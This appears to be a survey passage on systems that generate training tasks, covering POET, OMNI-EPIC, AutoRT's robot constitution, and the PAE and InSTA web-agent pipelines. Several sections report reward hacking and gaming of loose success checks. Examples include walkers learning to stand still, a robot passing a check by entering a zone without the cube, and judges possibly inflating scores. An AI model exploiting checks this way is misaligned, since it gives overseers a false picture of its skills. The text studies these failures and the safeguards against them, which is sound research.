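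## From POET to OMNI-EPIC: tasks written as program code

LMA3 writes its own goals, but people built the kitchen where it pursues them. The systems in this section also build the world where the solver practises, first from a short list of numbers and later from program code. As the encodings became richer, the designers could rule out less in advance and relied more on other ways of steering the system towards useful tasks.

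### POET's obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), a system that designs obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET keeps a population of courses and trains a separate neural network to cross each one. It starts with flat ground and makes new courses by changing the numbers that describe existing ones.

| Obstacle | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
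|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Surface roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

POET copies only courses on which their walkers already score at least 200. It admits a changed copy if the original course's walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the new course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones. It also occasionally tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker with a copy of one that does better.

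The researchers wrote the reward themselves. Walkers earn points for moving forward, lose a few for tilting and motor effort, and lose 100 for falling. A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

Before a run, the designers could list every kind of obstacle, its maximum size and the exact criterion for success. They left the order and combination of obstacles to POET, which helped it solve courses that direct training did not. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had created and solved, the best scores in five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

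### Terrain drawn by a network

POET eventually ran out of new courses that its short list of numbers could describe. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) tracked this with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers trained up to that point, and if a walker later solved it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations.

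Enhanced POET replaces the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The first networks are simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations add nodes and connections, which make the terrain more intricate. With this encoding and an improved algorithm, the count kept rising for all 60,000 iterations. It rose slightly more slowly after 30,000, which the researchers attribute to harder courses needing more training.

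The designers could no longer list the kinds of obstacle or cap a parameter such as gap width. They also lost their measure of novelty, which had compared courses by their obstacle parameters. Enhanced POET instead compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. It runs all current and archived walkers on a course, limits very high and very low scores, and ranks the walkers by score. A course is novel if its ranking differs from those of the most similar courses. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground but first among tall stumps. With the original encoding, this measure led to courses as varied and difficult as the hand-designed measure did, but took about 82% more computation.

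Once again, giving up control over the terrain produced courses that other methods could not solve. The researchers took 15 courses from different stages of five runs and tried to solve them with the same amount of computation as Enhanced POET, either directly or with a hand-made curriculum that gradually changed flat ground into the final terrain. Both approaches did significantly worse than it did on courses from the middle and end of the runs.

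The network still gives only one height for each position, so it can't produce tunnels or overhangs, and it can't represent moving platforms. The task was always to travel from left to right. Wang and colleagues expect even this system to eventually run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross.

### Darwin Completeness

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, lists things that the original POET could never include in a task, such as doors, swimming, chess and mathematics. He calls an encoding that can express every possible learning environment "Darwin Complete", after Turing completeness, the property of a programming language that can express any computation. Clune, who also worked on POET, thinks an open-ended process might one day produce general artificial intelligence, as evolution produced human intelligence. He wants a Darwin Complete encoding because nobody knows which environments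 that would require.

One candidate is a neural network that generates training data directly. Clune describes a network that learned to produce images for teaching another network to read handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster than it did from real digits, but the images looked nothing like digits to a person. If tasks were encoded this way, designers might be unable to tell what a task teaches by looking at it, whereas they can at least read a program with a written description.

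A Darwin Complete encoding would also contain endlessly many useless tasks. Scoring tasks by difficulty doesn't remove them, so an agent could spend forever learning to arrange the same cutlery in slightly different ways. The larger the task space, the more the system depends on its selector, the part that chooses which tasks are worth training on.

### From formulas to a model of interestingness

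Researchers had tried to write formulas for novelty, diversity and curiosity. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that these formulas fail when a system optimises them. A system rewarded for novelty, for instance, can produce many solutions that differ on the surface but are all trivial. A robot's neural network has a nearly infinite number of settings that make the robot fall over immediately, and rewarding differences between settings would reward all of these.

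OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model to select tasks. The theory is that people write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on this text will have learned the difference. OMNI calls a model in this role a model of interestingness.

OMNI first favours tasks with high learning progress, as MAGELLAN does. The language model then receives a list of tasks the agent does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. If it labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies the task's sampling weight by 0.001.

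Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that repeated them, such as collecting several pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20%.

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
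|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The researchers compared OMNI with a version that used an ideal judge, and the two did about equally well. But the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting, and repeated wood-collecting is easy to recognize as boring. They got similar results when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting ones. These experiments show that a language model can spot redundant tasks, but give less evidence about whether it can tell which new skill is worth learning.

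In a simulated kitchen, the researchers also had GPT-4 propose the tasks and write code to check them. Agents learned 13 tasks this way, compared with two when randomly generated tasks were selected by learning progress and none when agents practised random tasks without selection. Most of the random tasks were too hard.

One of the tasks GPT-4 proposed was to slice a potato with a knife. Its code for checking the task required the potato to be visible, then the knife, and then the potato to be sliced. This check was looser than the instruction because it did not require the agent to pick up the knife.

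### One task in OMNI-EPIC

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach from individual goals to whole environments. EPIC stands for Environments Programmed in Code. A language model writes a Python program that builds the world, moves the objects in it, calculates the reward, determines when an attempt ends and checks for success. In POET, the designers had written the reward and the definition of success themselves.

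The solver in the main experiments is a small simulated robot that can drive forward and backward, turn either way, jump or do nothing. One of its tasks was to cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments. It came about as follows:

1. The archive started with three descriptions from the researchers: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. By this point, it also held a bridge whose segments moved up and down. The robot had learned to cross both bridges.
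2. The system picks an archived task at random and retrieves similar ones, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting. In this case, it combined the two bridges.
3. Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a program. If the program doesn't run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
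4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The system discards tasks that fail this second check.
5. The robot trains for two million steps, which takes about an hour. It starts with the policy from the most similar task it has learned, here the bridge with moving segments.
6. The program's success check decides whether the robot has completed the task. The robot passed, so the new bridge entered the archive as a learned task.

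If the robot fails, a language model revises the program, perhaps by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the robot trains again. If it still fails after a limited number of revisions, the task enters the archive as a failure. Failures also influence later proposals. For example, after the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, new platform tasks no longer involved pushing anything.

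### Two hundred tasks without a robot

Training takes time, so the researchers also ran 200 iterations without training the robot and assumed that it would succeed at every task. The starting tasks had no moving scenery or opponents. The system later described dodgeball, a search of a two-storey building, table service in a busy restaurant, and football with moving defenders and a goalkeeper.

This run shows how varied the model's ideas are, but not whether the tasks are possible, and some of them clearly don't suit the robot. In the published prompt, the researchers tell the model that the robot can't grab, lift, carry or stack objects, and that it shouldn't propose tasks that require these actions. Several tasks from the long run require them, including the restaurant task and one where the robot must carry a heavy ball back to its starting point. If the run used the published prompt, the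 model did not follow it reliably.

The code can also replace an impossible task with a different one. In a construction-site task, the robot must pick up bricks, metal and planks and put them in the correct bins. The program counts an object as picked up when the robot touches it, and as placed when the object touches the right bin. The bins are solid blocks. The robot could therefore pass by pushing each object against the right block and returning to its starting point. This suits the robot better than the written task, but a designer who read only the description would misunderstand what the robot was practising.

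### Results with training

Faldor and colleagues did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. In a separate comparison with 25 tasks and five repetitions, robots that started from an earlier policy learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for robots that learned each task from scratch.

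The examples from the archive also affected how many tasks the robot learned. In one run, the generator received randomly chosen examples instead of similar ones, and the robot learned only five tasks. In another, it received no failed examples, and the robot learned seven. When the prompt no longer asked for learnable tasks, the robot learned none. That last comparison is not entirely fair, because the changed prompt also asked for rich environments with many objects, which probably made the tasks harder.

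To measure diversity, the researchers converted each task's description and code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They reduced these lists to points on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a grid and counted the occupied squares. In the long runs without training, OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than either of two other versions, one without the archive and one without the instructions and checks for interesting tasks. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were not always significant. The measure also can't be used to tell whether tasks that look different need different skills.

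OMNI-EPIC measures progress with an extended version of ANNECS, which counts a task only if a language model also rates it as interesting compared with those already solved. On this measure, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both control versions, and its count rose throughout the runs.

### The same mistake in the reward and the check

A model that writes rewards can make mistakes, and an agent may then learn to collect reward without doing the task (reward hacking). Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't affect how the agent learns. For example, the reward might encourage a robot to move its joints rhythmically, while the check only tests whether it has run far enough.

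This separation helps when the reward is wrong and the check is right, but the same model writes both and can make the same mistake in each. In one published task, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone. The reward and the success check are both meant to measure the distance from the cube to the zone, but they use a function that measures the robot's distance from the zone instead. The robot therefore earns the reward for pushing the cube by approaching the zone itself, and it passes the check by entering the zone without the cube.

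Another program has a similar fault. The robot is supposed to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. But the check passes any robot that touches the wall, and the reward gives 10 points for the same contact. A robot could drive around the box and bump into the wall, then back away and do it again for another 10 points.

The check also affects learning in later tasks. It determines whether a task enters the archive as learned, and so which skills the generator treats the robot as having. The policy from a wrongly accepted task can become the starting point for training on the next one. Tasks with lenient checks are easier to pass, so they will tend to accumulate in the archive of learned tasks even if the robot never looks for loopholes. Revisions could make this worse, because the model receives the whole program, including the check, and can make a failed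 task easier to pass.

The researchers asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed the task. Their judgements matched those of the success check 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't separate failures that the check accepted, which give the system false information about the robot's skills, from successes that it rejected, which mostly waste training time. Because more than a quarter of the judgements disagreed with the check, the count of 16 learned tasks is only approximate.

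Faldor and colleagues had considered models that judge success from images, but found them too inaccurate in early tests.

### A similar model as the judge of interest

Claude 3 Opus proposes the tasks and GPT-4o judges them, so no model grades its own work. But both models learned from large amounts of human writing, so they may often agree on what sounds interesting. Claude 3 Opus could propose, and GPT-4o approve, an idea that is common in that writing but useless to a robot.

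GPT-4o's prompt also sets a low standard. A new task needs to meet only one of these conditions: being novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful. This may be why GPT-4o rejected just one task in the run described above. That run also contains two cube-pushing tasks with the same arena, cube and target sizes. They differ mainly in where the robot starts and when the attempt ends. Unless the second was a revision of the first, the check let through a near copy.

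The extended progress measure is partly circular because OMNI-EPIC uses a language model to judge whether tasks are interesting when selecting them, and the measure uses a language model to judge the same thing. Every task the robot learned also counted as interesting, so the extra condition excluded none of them. OMNI-EPIC still beat both control versions on the original ANNECS, so its advantage doesn't depend on the circular part. That advantage relies on the generated success checks, which determine which tasks count as solved.

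Zhang and colleagues expected any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it. They suggest training the model further on human feedback, as often as necessary. OMNI-EPIC optimises only weakly against its model of interestingness because its task generator is frozen.

### Enforced limits and written requests

OMNI-EPIC's designers could still enforce some limits. Every program runs in one physics simulator, PyBullet, and the main experiments use one robot with six actions. The robot has two million steps to learn each task, and the system counts a task that takes longer as a failure. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of simulator keeps the system from being Darwin Complete.

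Other limits are only requests in a prompt. The researchers ask for tasks that don't take too long, don't involve mazes and don't harm people. They also ask that each part of the reward in the code stay between −10 and 10, but the construction-site program gives 100 points for finishing. Tasks should also "align with human values and ethics", but the criteria GPT-4o uses to judge whether a task is interesting don't mention values or harm, so the second check doesn't test for this. In POET, a gap could never exceed its maximum width.

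The influence of the three starting tasks is less certain. OMNI-EPIC reports that runs with the same starting tasks led to quite different environments, and concludes that these tasks don't strongly limit diversity. But this result only shows that chance can send runs in different directions. Measuring the influence of the starting tasks would require changing them.

Faldor and colleagues suggest removing the simulator limit by letting the model download, modify or write simulators. Since Python is Turing complete, such a system could in principle create any environment a computer can simulate. The designers would give up their strongest remaining control over the tasks, and would need to isolate the computer running the code.

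### Later methods for testing generated tasks

Some later systems test the generated code before training on it. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, from 2025, checks that the code accepts the proposer's example solution and rejects its examples of failed attempts. An example in which the robot entered the target zone without the cube would have exposed the faulty program described above, but the proposer would have had to think of that failure. An example solution is also harder to supply for a robot than for a software agent, because someone or something has to work out the robot's movements first.

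The trial attempts in *OpenForgeRL*, from 2026, should catch worlds that don't work and checks that nobody can pass. They are less likely to catch a lenient check, because the attempt passes and nothing looks wrong.

The software self-play of Wei and colleagues has an advantage here because the original program provides a correct result for comparison. OMNI-EPIC has no such reference for a newly invented physical task. The closest substitute is a person who watches the robot and compares what it did with the written description.

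## AutoRT: written rules for tasks proposed to real robots

OMNI-EPIC's designers asked for tasks that don't harm people, though the tasks ran in a physics simulator, where they couldn't hurt anyone. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose tasks for real robots in four office buildings, where people were walking around. Each robot had a camera, a mobile base and one arm. The researchers wanted varied recordings of robots handling objects, which could be used to train better robot models. The robots outnumbered their supervisors, so the system had to come up with most of the tasks itself.

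AutoRT uses a prompted language model, with no extra training for the job, to propose tasks. The designers steered it with a written list of rules, which they call a robot constitution. The idea comes partly from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own output against written principles.

### The constitution

| Kind of rule | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
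| Foundational | Conduct towards people | A robot may not injure a human being |
| Safety | Tasks that are too risky for now | No interacting with sharp objects, such as a knife |
| Embodiment | Limits of the robot's body | It has one arm, so it can't open a bottle |
| Guidance | An optional request from a person | "Collect gardening tasks" |

The foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a person or to let one come to harm through inaction. Ahn and colleagues dropped the second part because their robots could do so little. They also moved self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the robots were to endanger people.

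The remaining safety rules exclude electrical objects and tasks involving living things. The other embodiment rule excludes lifting anything heavier than a book.

AutoRT includes the rules in both the proposer's prompt and the prompt for the admission filter, which is a second call to a language model. A model may fail to follow these rules, just as it may fail to follow OMNI-EPIC's request for ethical tasks. Unlike OMNI-EPIC, AutoRT uses its filter to check proposed tasks against the rules.

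### From a photograph to a task

Before AutoRT proposes tasks, it randomly picks how the robot will carry one out. A person can control the robot remotely, a scripted routine can pick up an object, or RT-2, a neural network, can turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the example Ahn and colleagues illustrate, AutoRT picks remote control.

The robot drives to a spot near some objects and takes a picture. A vision-language model describes the scene in text and lists soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. The proposer receives this text and the rules. Because a person will be operating the arm, its prompt also specifies "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions" and no "boring pick and place". The proposer then generates five tasks.

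The filter assigns each task to one of the three methods or rejects it with a reason. Its prompt contains worked examples, such as rejecting "peel the banana" because it takes two arms and "pick up a shadow" because a shadow isn't a real object. In this scene, the filter assigns two tasks to remote control and two to RT-2, and rejects the fifth because it needs two arms. AutoRT picks one of the two remote-control tasks at random, and a person operates the robot to carry it out. AutoRT then scores how different the recording looks from earlier ones, and the robot starts again.

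### Seven months of tasks

Over seven months, 53 robots recorded about 77,000 episodes, with more than 20 running at the busiest times. The proposer generated over 6,650 different instructions.

| Method | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% |
| Remote control | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

In about 95% of the episodes, then, the proposer could only write "pick" and an object's name. The designers limited remote control because it took up people's time, and they used RT-2 less after it performed badly in unfamiliar rooms. These practical decisions shaped the tasks at least as much as the constitution did.

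Several safeguards did not depend on the language model following its instructions. A robot had to stay within set driving bounds and paused if the force on its joints passed a limit. Anyone could stop it with a physical button. Unless a barrier enclosed the workspace, at least one person had to keep every robot in sight. One person usually supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Remote operators checked each task before doing it.

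People also removed dangerous objects from the rooms in advance. To add variety, they gathered over 100 objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans, and set out a different selection each day. The proposer suggests tasks only for what the robot sees, so people can also control the tasks by arranging the room, which doesn't rely on a model following written rules.

### How many bad tasks the rules stopped

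Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 228 (88%) acceptable, meaning safe and feasible. After filtering, 200 of the remaining 214 (93%) were acceptable. The prompt used to generate the tasks already included the rules, so the increase measures only the effect of filtering.

That pass caught 17 of the 31 bad tasks. It also rejected 28 good ones, which the researchers consider a better mistake than letting bad tasks through. The 14 bad tasks it missed were all meant for remote control, where the prompt was written to encourage variety, and the human operators refused them.

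To test the rules, the researchers set up five scenes with people, sharp items, lifelike toy animals and other things the robot should leave alone. They compared three prompts for the proposer. One asked for unsafe tasks and gave examples like "pick pen and poke person". The table shows how many of the tasks were safe and feasible.

| Proposer's prompt | No filter | Filter without the rules | Filter with the rules |
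|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Neutral, without the rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Includes the rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Without the rules, the filter was nearly useless, even though its prompt still contained the worked examples of rejected tasks. With the rules, it caught 34 of the 36 bad tasks from the unsafe prompt. When the proposer had also been given the rules, the filter caught only 10 of 15 bad tasks and rejected 10 good ones. Perhaps the proposer had already avoided the obvious violations, leaving the filter with harder cases. The numbers are small, but one in six of the tasks that passed both stages was still bad.

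One of the test scenes contained scissors and a fire extinguisher. The filter rejected every task that used the scissors, including cutting a piece of paper, a reasonable office task. It rejected moving the extinguisher to a safety cabinet because the extinguisher was too heavy, but allowed the robot to rotate it to check the label. A short rule is easy to apply to a named object but works less well when the danger depends on what the robot does with the object.

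### Constitutions written by a model

People can't list every dangerous task in advance, so Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried generating the rules from data in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes ASIMOV as a test of whether a robot model's decisions follow codified safety rules.

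Their system generates rules from this kind of real-world material and merges them into constitutions. It then automatically amends the rules to add nuance. To take an invented example, it might narrow a ban on touching knives to a ban on handing someone a knife blade first. People can still read and change the resulting text.

Judgements made with the best generated constitution matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, a higher rate than with human-written constitutions or with no constitution.

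Agreement may be lower in practice, because Sermanet and colleagues used generative models to create the test scenarios as well as the rules, and both could miss the same kinds of danger. Designers also have to write some rules themselves, because a model can't guess, for example, that AutoRT's robots have only one arm.

### What the filter can't see

AutoRT's language model receives only a vision model's text description of the room. Ahn and colleagues warn that invented objects and blurred images can lead to errors in later steps. If the vision model labels a knife as a ruler, the language model won't apply the rule about sharp objects.

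The filter receives even less information. Its published prompt contains the rules, the available methods, the worked examples and the proposed tasks, but no description of the scene, so it cannot distinguish whether "Pick up the cup" refers to an empty cup or one full of hot coffee next to someone's hand.

Letting a model see the scene while it applies the rules doesn't fully solve this. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the first benchmark. In one part, a model receives an image and a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum weight or a type of gripper, and has to point to objects the robot may handle. The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best of them had the most trouble with rules about the gripper's shape and type.

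The models did much better with text than with video. Given written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. With videos, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1. A model can therefore interpret a written rule correctly and still fail to detect when it applies.

Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples to list every object in an image and check each one against the rule before answering. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations. The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the major models they tested.

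In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and passes them to another model that moves the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor and other leading models. The model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and had it resume work once the area was clear.

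The company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help could cover situations that no rule describes. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), another survey, likewise argues that robot models need to assess risk and uncertainty as well as follow predefined rules. However, the announcements don't give scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, and they describe robots that carry out users' requests, which is easier to supervise than a system that invents the tasks.

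Google DeepMind combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards instead of relying on the model alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. AutoRT already worked this way, since its operators caught the bad tasks that the filter missed.

### Safe tasks that teach little

Most of the constitution concerns what a robot shouldn't or can't do. A robot could obey all of those rules by repeatedly moving the same sponge back and forth. Only the guidance rule directs the robot toward particular tasks, and it was quite effective. Ahn and colleagues generated 75 tasks with requests such as "how would you clean this mess?" and 75 without. With a request, 61% of the tasks were relevant to it, compared with 28% without. The share of feasible tasks fell slightly, from 83% to 77%.

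Without the request to clean up, the proposer suggested moving a toy from the table to the desk and from the desk to the table. With the request, it suggested putting the toy in a storage bin and a glass in the dishwasher. It also suggested unplugging a cable from some electronics, although its prompt contained the rule against handling electrical objects. These proposals had not yet been filtered.

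People can guide AutoRT only if they know what they want the robot to practise. Otherwise, AutoRT aims for diversity, which is easier to measure. On average, its instructions differed from each other slightly more than the hand-designed instructions in three earlier datasets did, and its recordings looked more varied than those of RT-1, an earlier robot model. But a high diversity score doesn't make a task useful. In a pilot study, the robot announced its visual diversity score after each episode, and supervisors rearranged the room to raise it, leaving crooked tables, overturned recycling bins and objects piled on chairs.

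The researchers also ran a small test of whether the recordings were useful for training. They trained RT-1 further on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT's. Its successes rose from 0 to 3 in 24 attempts at picking up objects from different heights, and from 1 to 3 in 10 attempts at wiping. When they used only the remote-controlled episodes, which had the highest visual diversity, it succeeded in 2 of 10 wiping attempts and none of the 24 picking attempts. There were far more scripted episodes, which may explain the difference, but the simple picking described as "boring" in the remote-control prompt seems to have been useful practice.

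## PAE and InSTA: tasks proposed for live websites

Designers who let a language model set tasks on live websites control much less of the setting than AutoRT's supervisors, who could remove scissors from a room before a robot arrived and stop the robot with a button. This is because other people own the websites and are using them at the same time. But live websites offer far more variety than an office or a simulator can.

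Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, trained an agent on tasks that a prompted model, the proposer, had written for real sites such as Amazon and GitHub. The agent sees a screenshot of a page and can click, type, scroll, go back or give an answer, with 10 steps for each task. A judge then uses the last three screenshots and the agent's answer to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Training makes the agent imitate its successful attempts, including the reasoning it wrote before each action. Neither the proposer nor the judge changes during training. In the main experiments, both are Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with different prompts.

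### Stand-ins for the user

Zhou and colleagues describe web browsing as a decision problem, M = {S, A, T, R, H, C}. S is the set of possible situations, A is the set of actions, T determines how a site responds to an action, and H is the number of steps allowed. C is the true distribution of tasks that real users will ask for, and R is the true reward, which is whether the result satisfies them.

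The agent can learn about T by using a browser, but C and R stay hidden throughout training. PAE replaces C with Ĉ(z), the tasks that the proposer writes when given information z about a site, and replaces R with R̂, the judge's verdict. Training therefore raises the average of R̂(π, c) for a policy π over tasks c from Ĉ(z). The designers hope that this also raises the average of R(π, c) over tasks from C.

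Training can go wrong if the proposer writes tasks that users would never ask for, or if the judge accepts work that wouldn't satisfy them. Because the proposer is frozen, training can't bring its tasks closer to what users want.

For a well-known site, z can be just the site's name. The prompt asks the proposer to imagine a likely user and write 25 varied tasks, each taking three to seven steps. A person should always be able to complete the tasks, and the last three screenshots and the agent's answer should be enough to judge the result. In the experiments on live sites, the proposer wrote 100,000 tasks before training began, so the tasks did not adapt to the agent's progress.

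The proposer can't always infer what a site can do from its name. For OpenStreetMap, it proposed looking up the current showtimes at the cinema nearest to an address, which the map doesn't include. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried giving the proposer screenshots they had collected while using each site. This raised the agent's success rate on map tasks from 19.5% to 21.7%, but made little difference on a forum and a shop, where the test tasks were simpler. Impossible tasks mainly waste time in PAE, because the agent learns only from attempts that the judge accepts.

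### What the invented tasks taught

The agents were versions of LLaVa, an open model that could hardly use a website at all. The researchers first trained it on demonstrations by Claude 3 Sonnet, then had it practise on the proposed tasks. They tested it in three settings:

- WebVoyager has 557 tasks on 13 live sites.
- WebArena Easy has 208 tasks on privately hosted copies of a map, a forum and a shop. The researchers rewrote the forum and shop tasks because agents almost never completed the originals.
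- The third test has 500 tasks on 85 other live sites, where the agent did not practise.

| Agent | Proposer and judge | WebVoyager | WebArena Easy | Other sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVa-7B | None (demonstrations only) | 14.9% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| LLaVa-7B | Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.3% | 24.6% | 16.3% |
| LLaVa-7B | Qwen2VL-72B | 23.6% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
| LLaVa-7B | Qwen2VL-7B | 21.7% | 23.1% | 13.7% |
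| LLaVa-34B | None (demonstrations only) | 22.2% | – | 16.1% |
| LLaVa-34B | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.0% | – | 21.4% |

The previous best open model, Qwen2VL-72B, scored 22.6% on WebVoyager. By June 2026, a model with only 4 billion parameters had reached 74.1% on a slightly different selection of WebVoyager tasks.

Claude 3 Sonnet judged the agent's attempts during training and also scored its WebVoyager attempts, so an agent that had learned to get high ratings without completing tasks could receive an inflated score. The WebArena Easy results are stronger evidence because programs checked those tasks and the gain was similar.

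The gains on the 85 other sites suggest that the agent learned general browsing skills. The demonstrations came from those sites, but they don't explain the gains because every agent started from the same demonstrations. However, Claude 3 Sonnet also wrote the 500 test tasks, so the test shows transfer to new sites but provides less evidence about whether the agent could handle requests from real users.

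The most surprising result is how much a weak model helped as proposer and judge. Qwen2VL-7B completed only 1.4% of the WebVoyager tasks and 7.5% of the WebArena Easy tasks itself, yet it improved an agent that was already much better. Zhou and colleagues explain that it is easier to think of a common shopping task, or to recognise the right product in a basket, than to find the product. Because they replaced the proposer and the judge together, the experiment doesn't show how good each has to be.

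Later work suggests that the judge is the riskier place to use a weaker model. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model mentioned above on live sites. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without training it to judge, the agent earned higher rewards but completed fewer tasks in tests.

### A million sites, one task each

PAE's agents practised on a small number of well-known sites. InSTA, the pipeline in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025), proposes tasks for a far larger part of the web. It starts with the million highest-ranked sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The proposer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives only a site's domain name. It either writes one task of at most 20 words or answers "N/A", which removes the site. It processed the million names in 14 hours and kept 146,746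 sites.

The prompt tells the proposer to skip harmful or adult sites, sites that require an account, and addresses that aren't meant for human visitors. If the proposer is unsure about a site, it should skip it. Tasks must not change anything on the web.

The proposer also sees 16 examples, drawn at random from a list of 100 that the researchers hand-picked. Part of the published list seems to be misaligned by one line. It pairs the site of TED, which publishes talks, with a request for ocean temperature data, and the US ocean agency's site with a request for consumer behaviour data. Nobody measured whether this led to more impossible tasks, but it shows that a mistake in the examples can go unnoticed.

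To test the safety check, the researchers chose 50 suitable and 50 unsuitable sites. To test the tasks, they had models and a person write tasks for 100 other sites, then personally tried to complete them.

| Filter and task writer | Accuracy of safety check | Unsuitable sites caught | Feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 89% |
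| Human | 75% | 84% | 54% |

In the headline comparisons, 97% against 75% and 89% against 54%, each human figure comes from one person, who wasn't allowed to visit the sites. That person's tasks were about as feasible as the models' on popular sites but much less feasible on obscure ones. Someone who could look at each site first would probably do better. The 97% and 89% are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Trabucco and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for the million sites because it was cheaper. If Llama's 75% feasibility rate held there, nearly 37,000 of the tasks would be impossible.

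Agents based on Llama 3.1 70B then attempted the tasks, and a judge based on the same model rated 16.7% of them, or about 24,500 tasks, as successful with full confidence. In a smaller test against human labels, about 13% of these full-confidence ratings were wrong.

The researchers kept 7,463 of the successful attempts as demonstrations and set aside 500 of these as a test. They compared agents trained on each of two collections of human demonstrations with agents trained on a mix of human and InSTA demonstrations. On the 500 held-out demonstrations, the mix raised the rate of correct actions by 149% for one collection and 156% for the other, relative to human data alone. On the collections' own tests, adding InSTA's data made little difference when all the human data was used. The test that showed the large gains came from the same pipeline as the InSTA training data, though it also covers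 many more sites.

### What a small error means at this scale

The safety test used equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable sites, but nobody knows the proportions among the million. To illustrate why this matters, the following calculation applies a filter with Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rates from the test to a million sites. It assumes the filter misses 2% of unsuitable sites and wrongly rejects 4% of suitable ones.

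| Unsuitable sites in the million | Unsuitable sites admitted | Suitable sites admitted | Unsuitable share of admitted sites | Filter's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 864,000 | 0.2% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 480,000 | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 18,000 | 96,000 | 15.8% | 97.8% |

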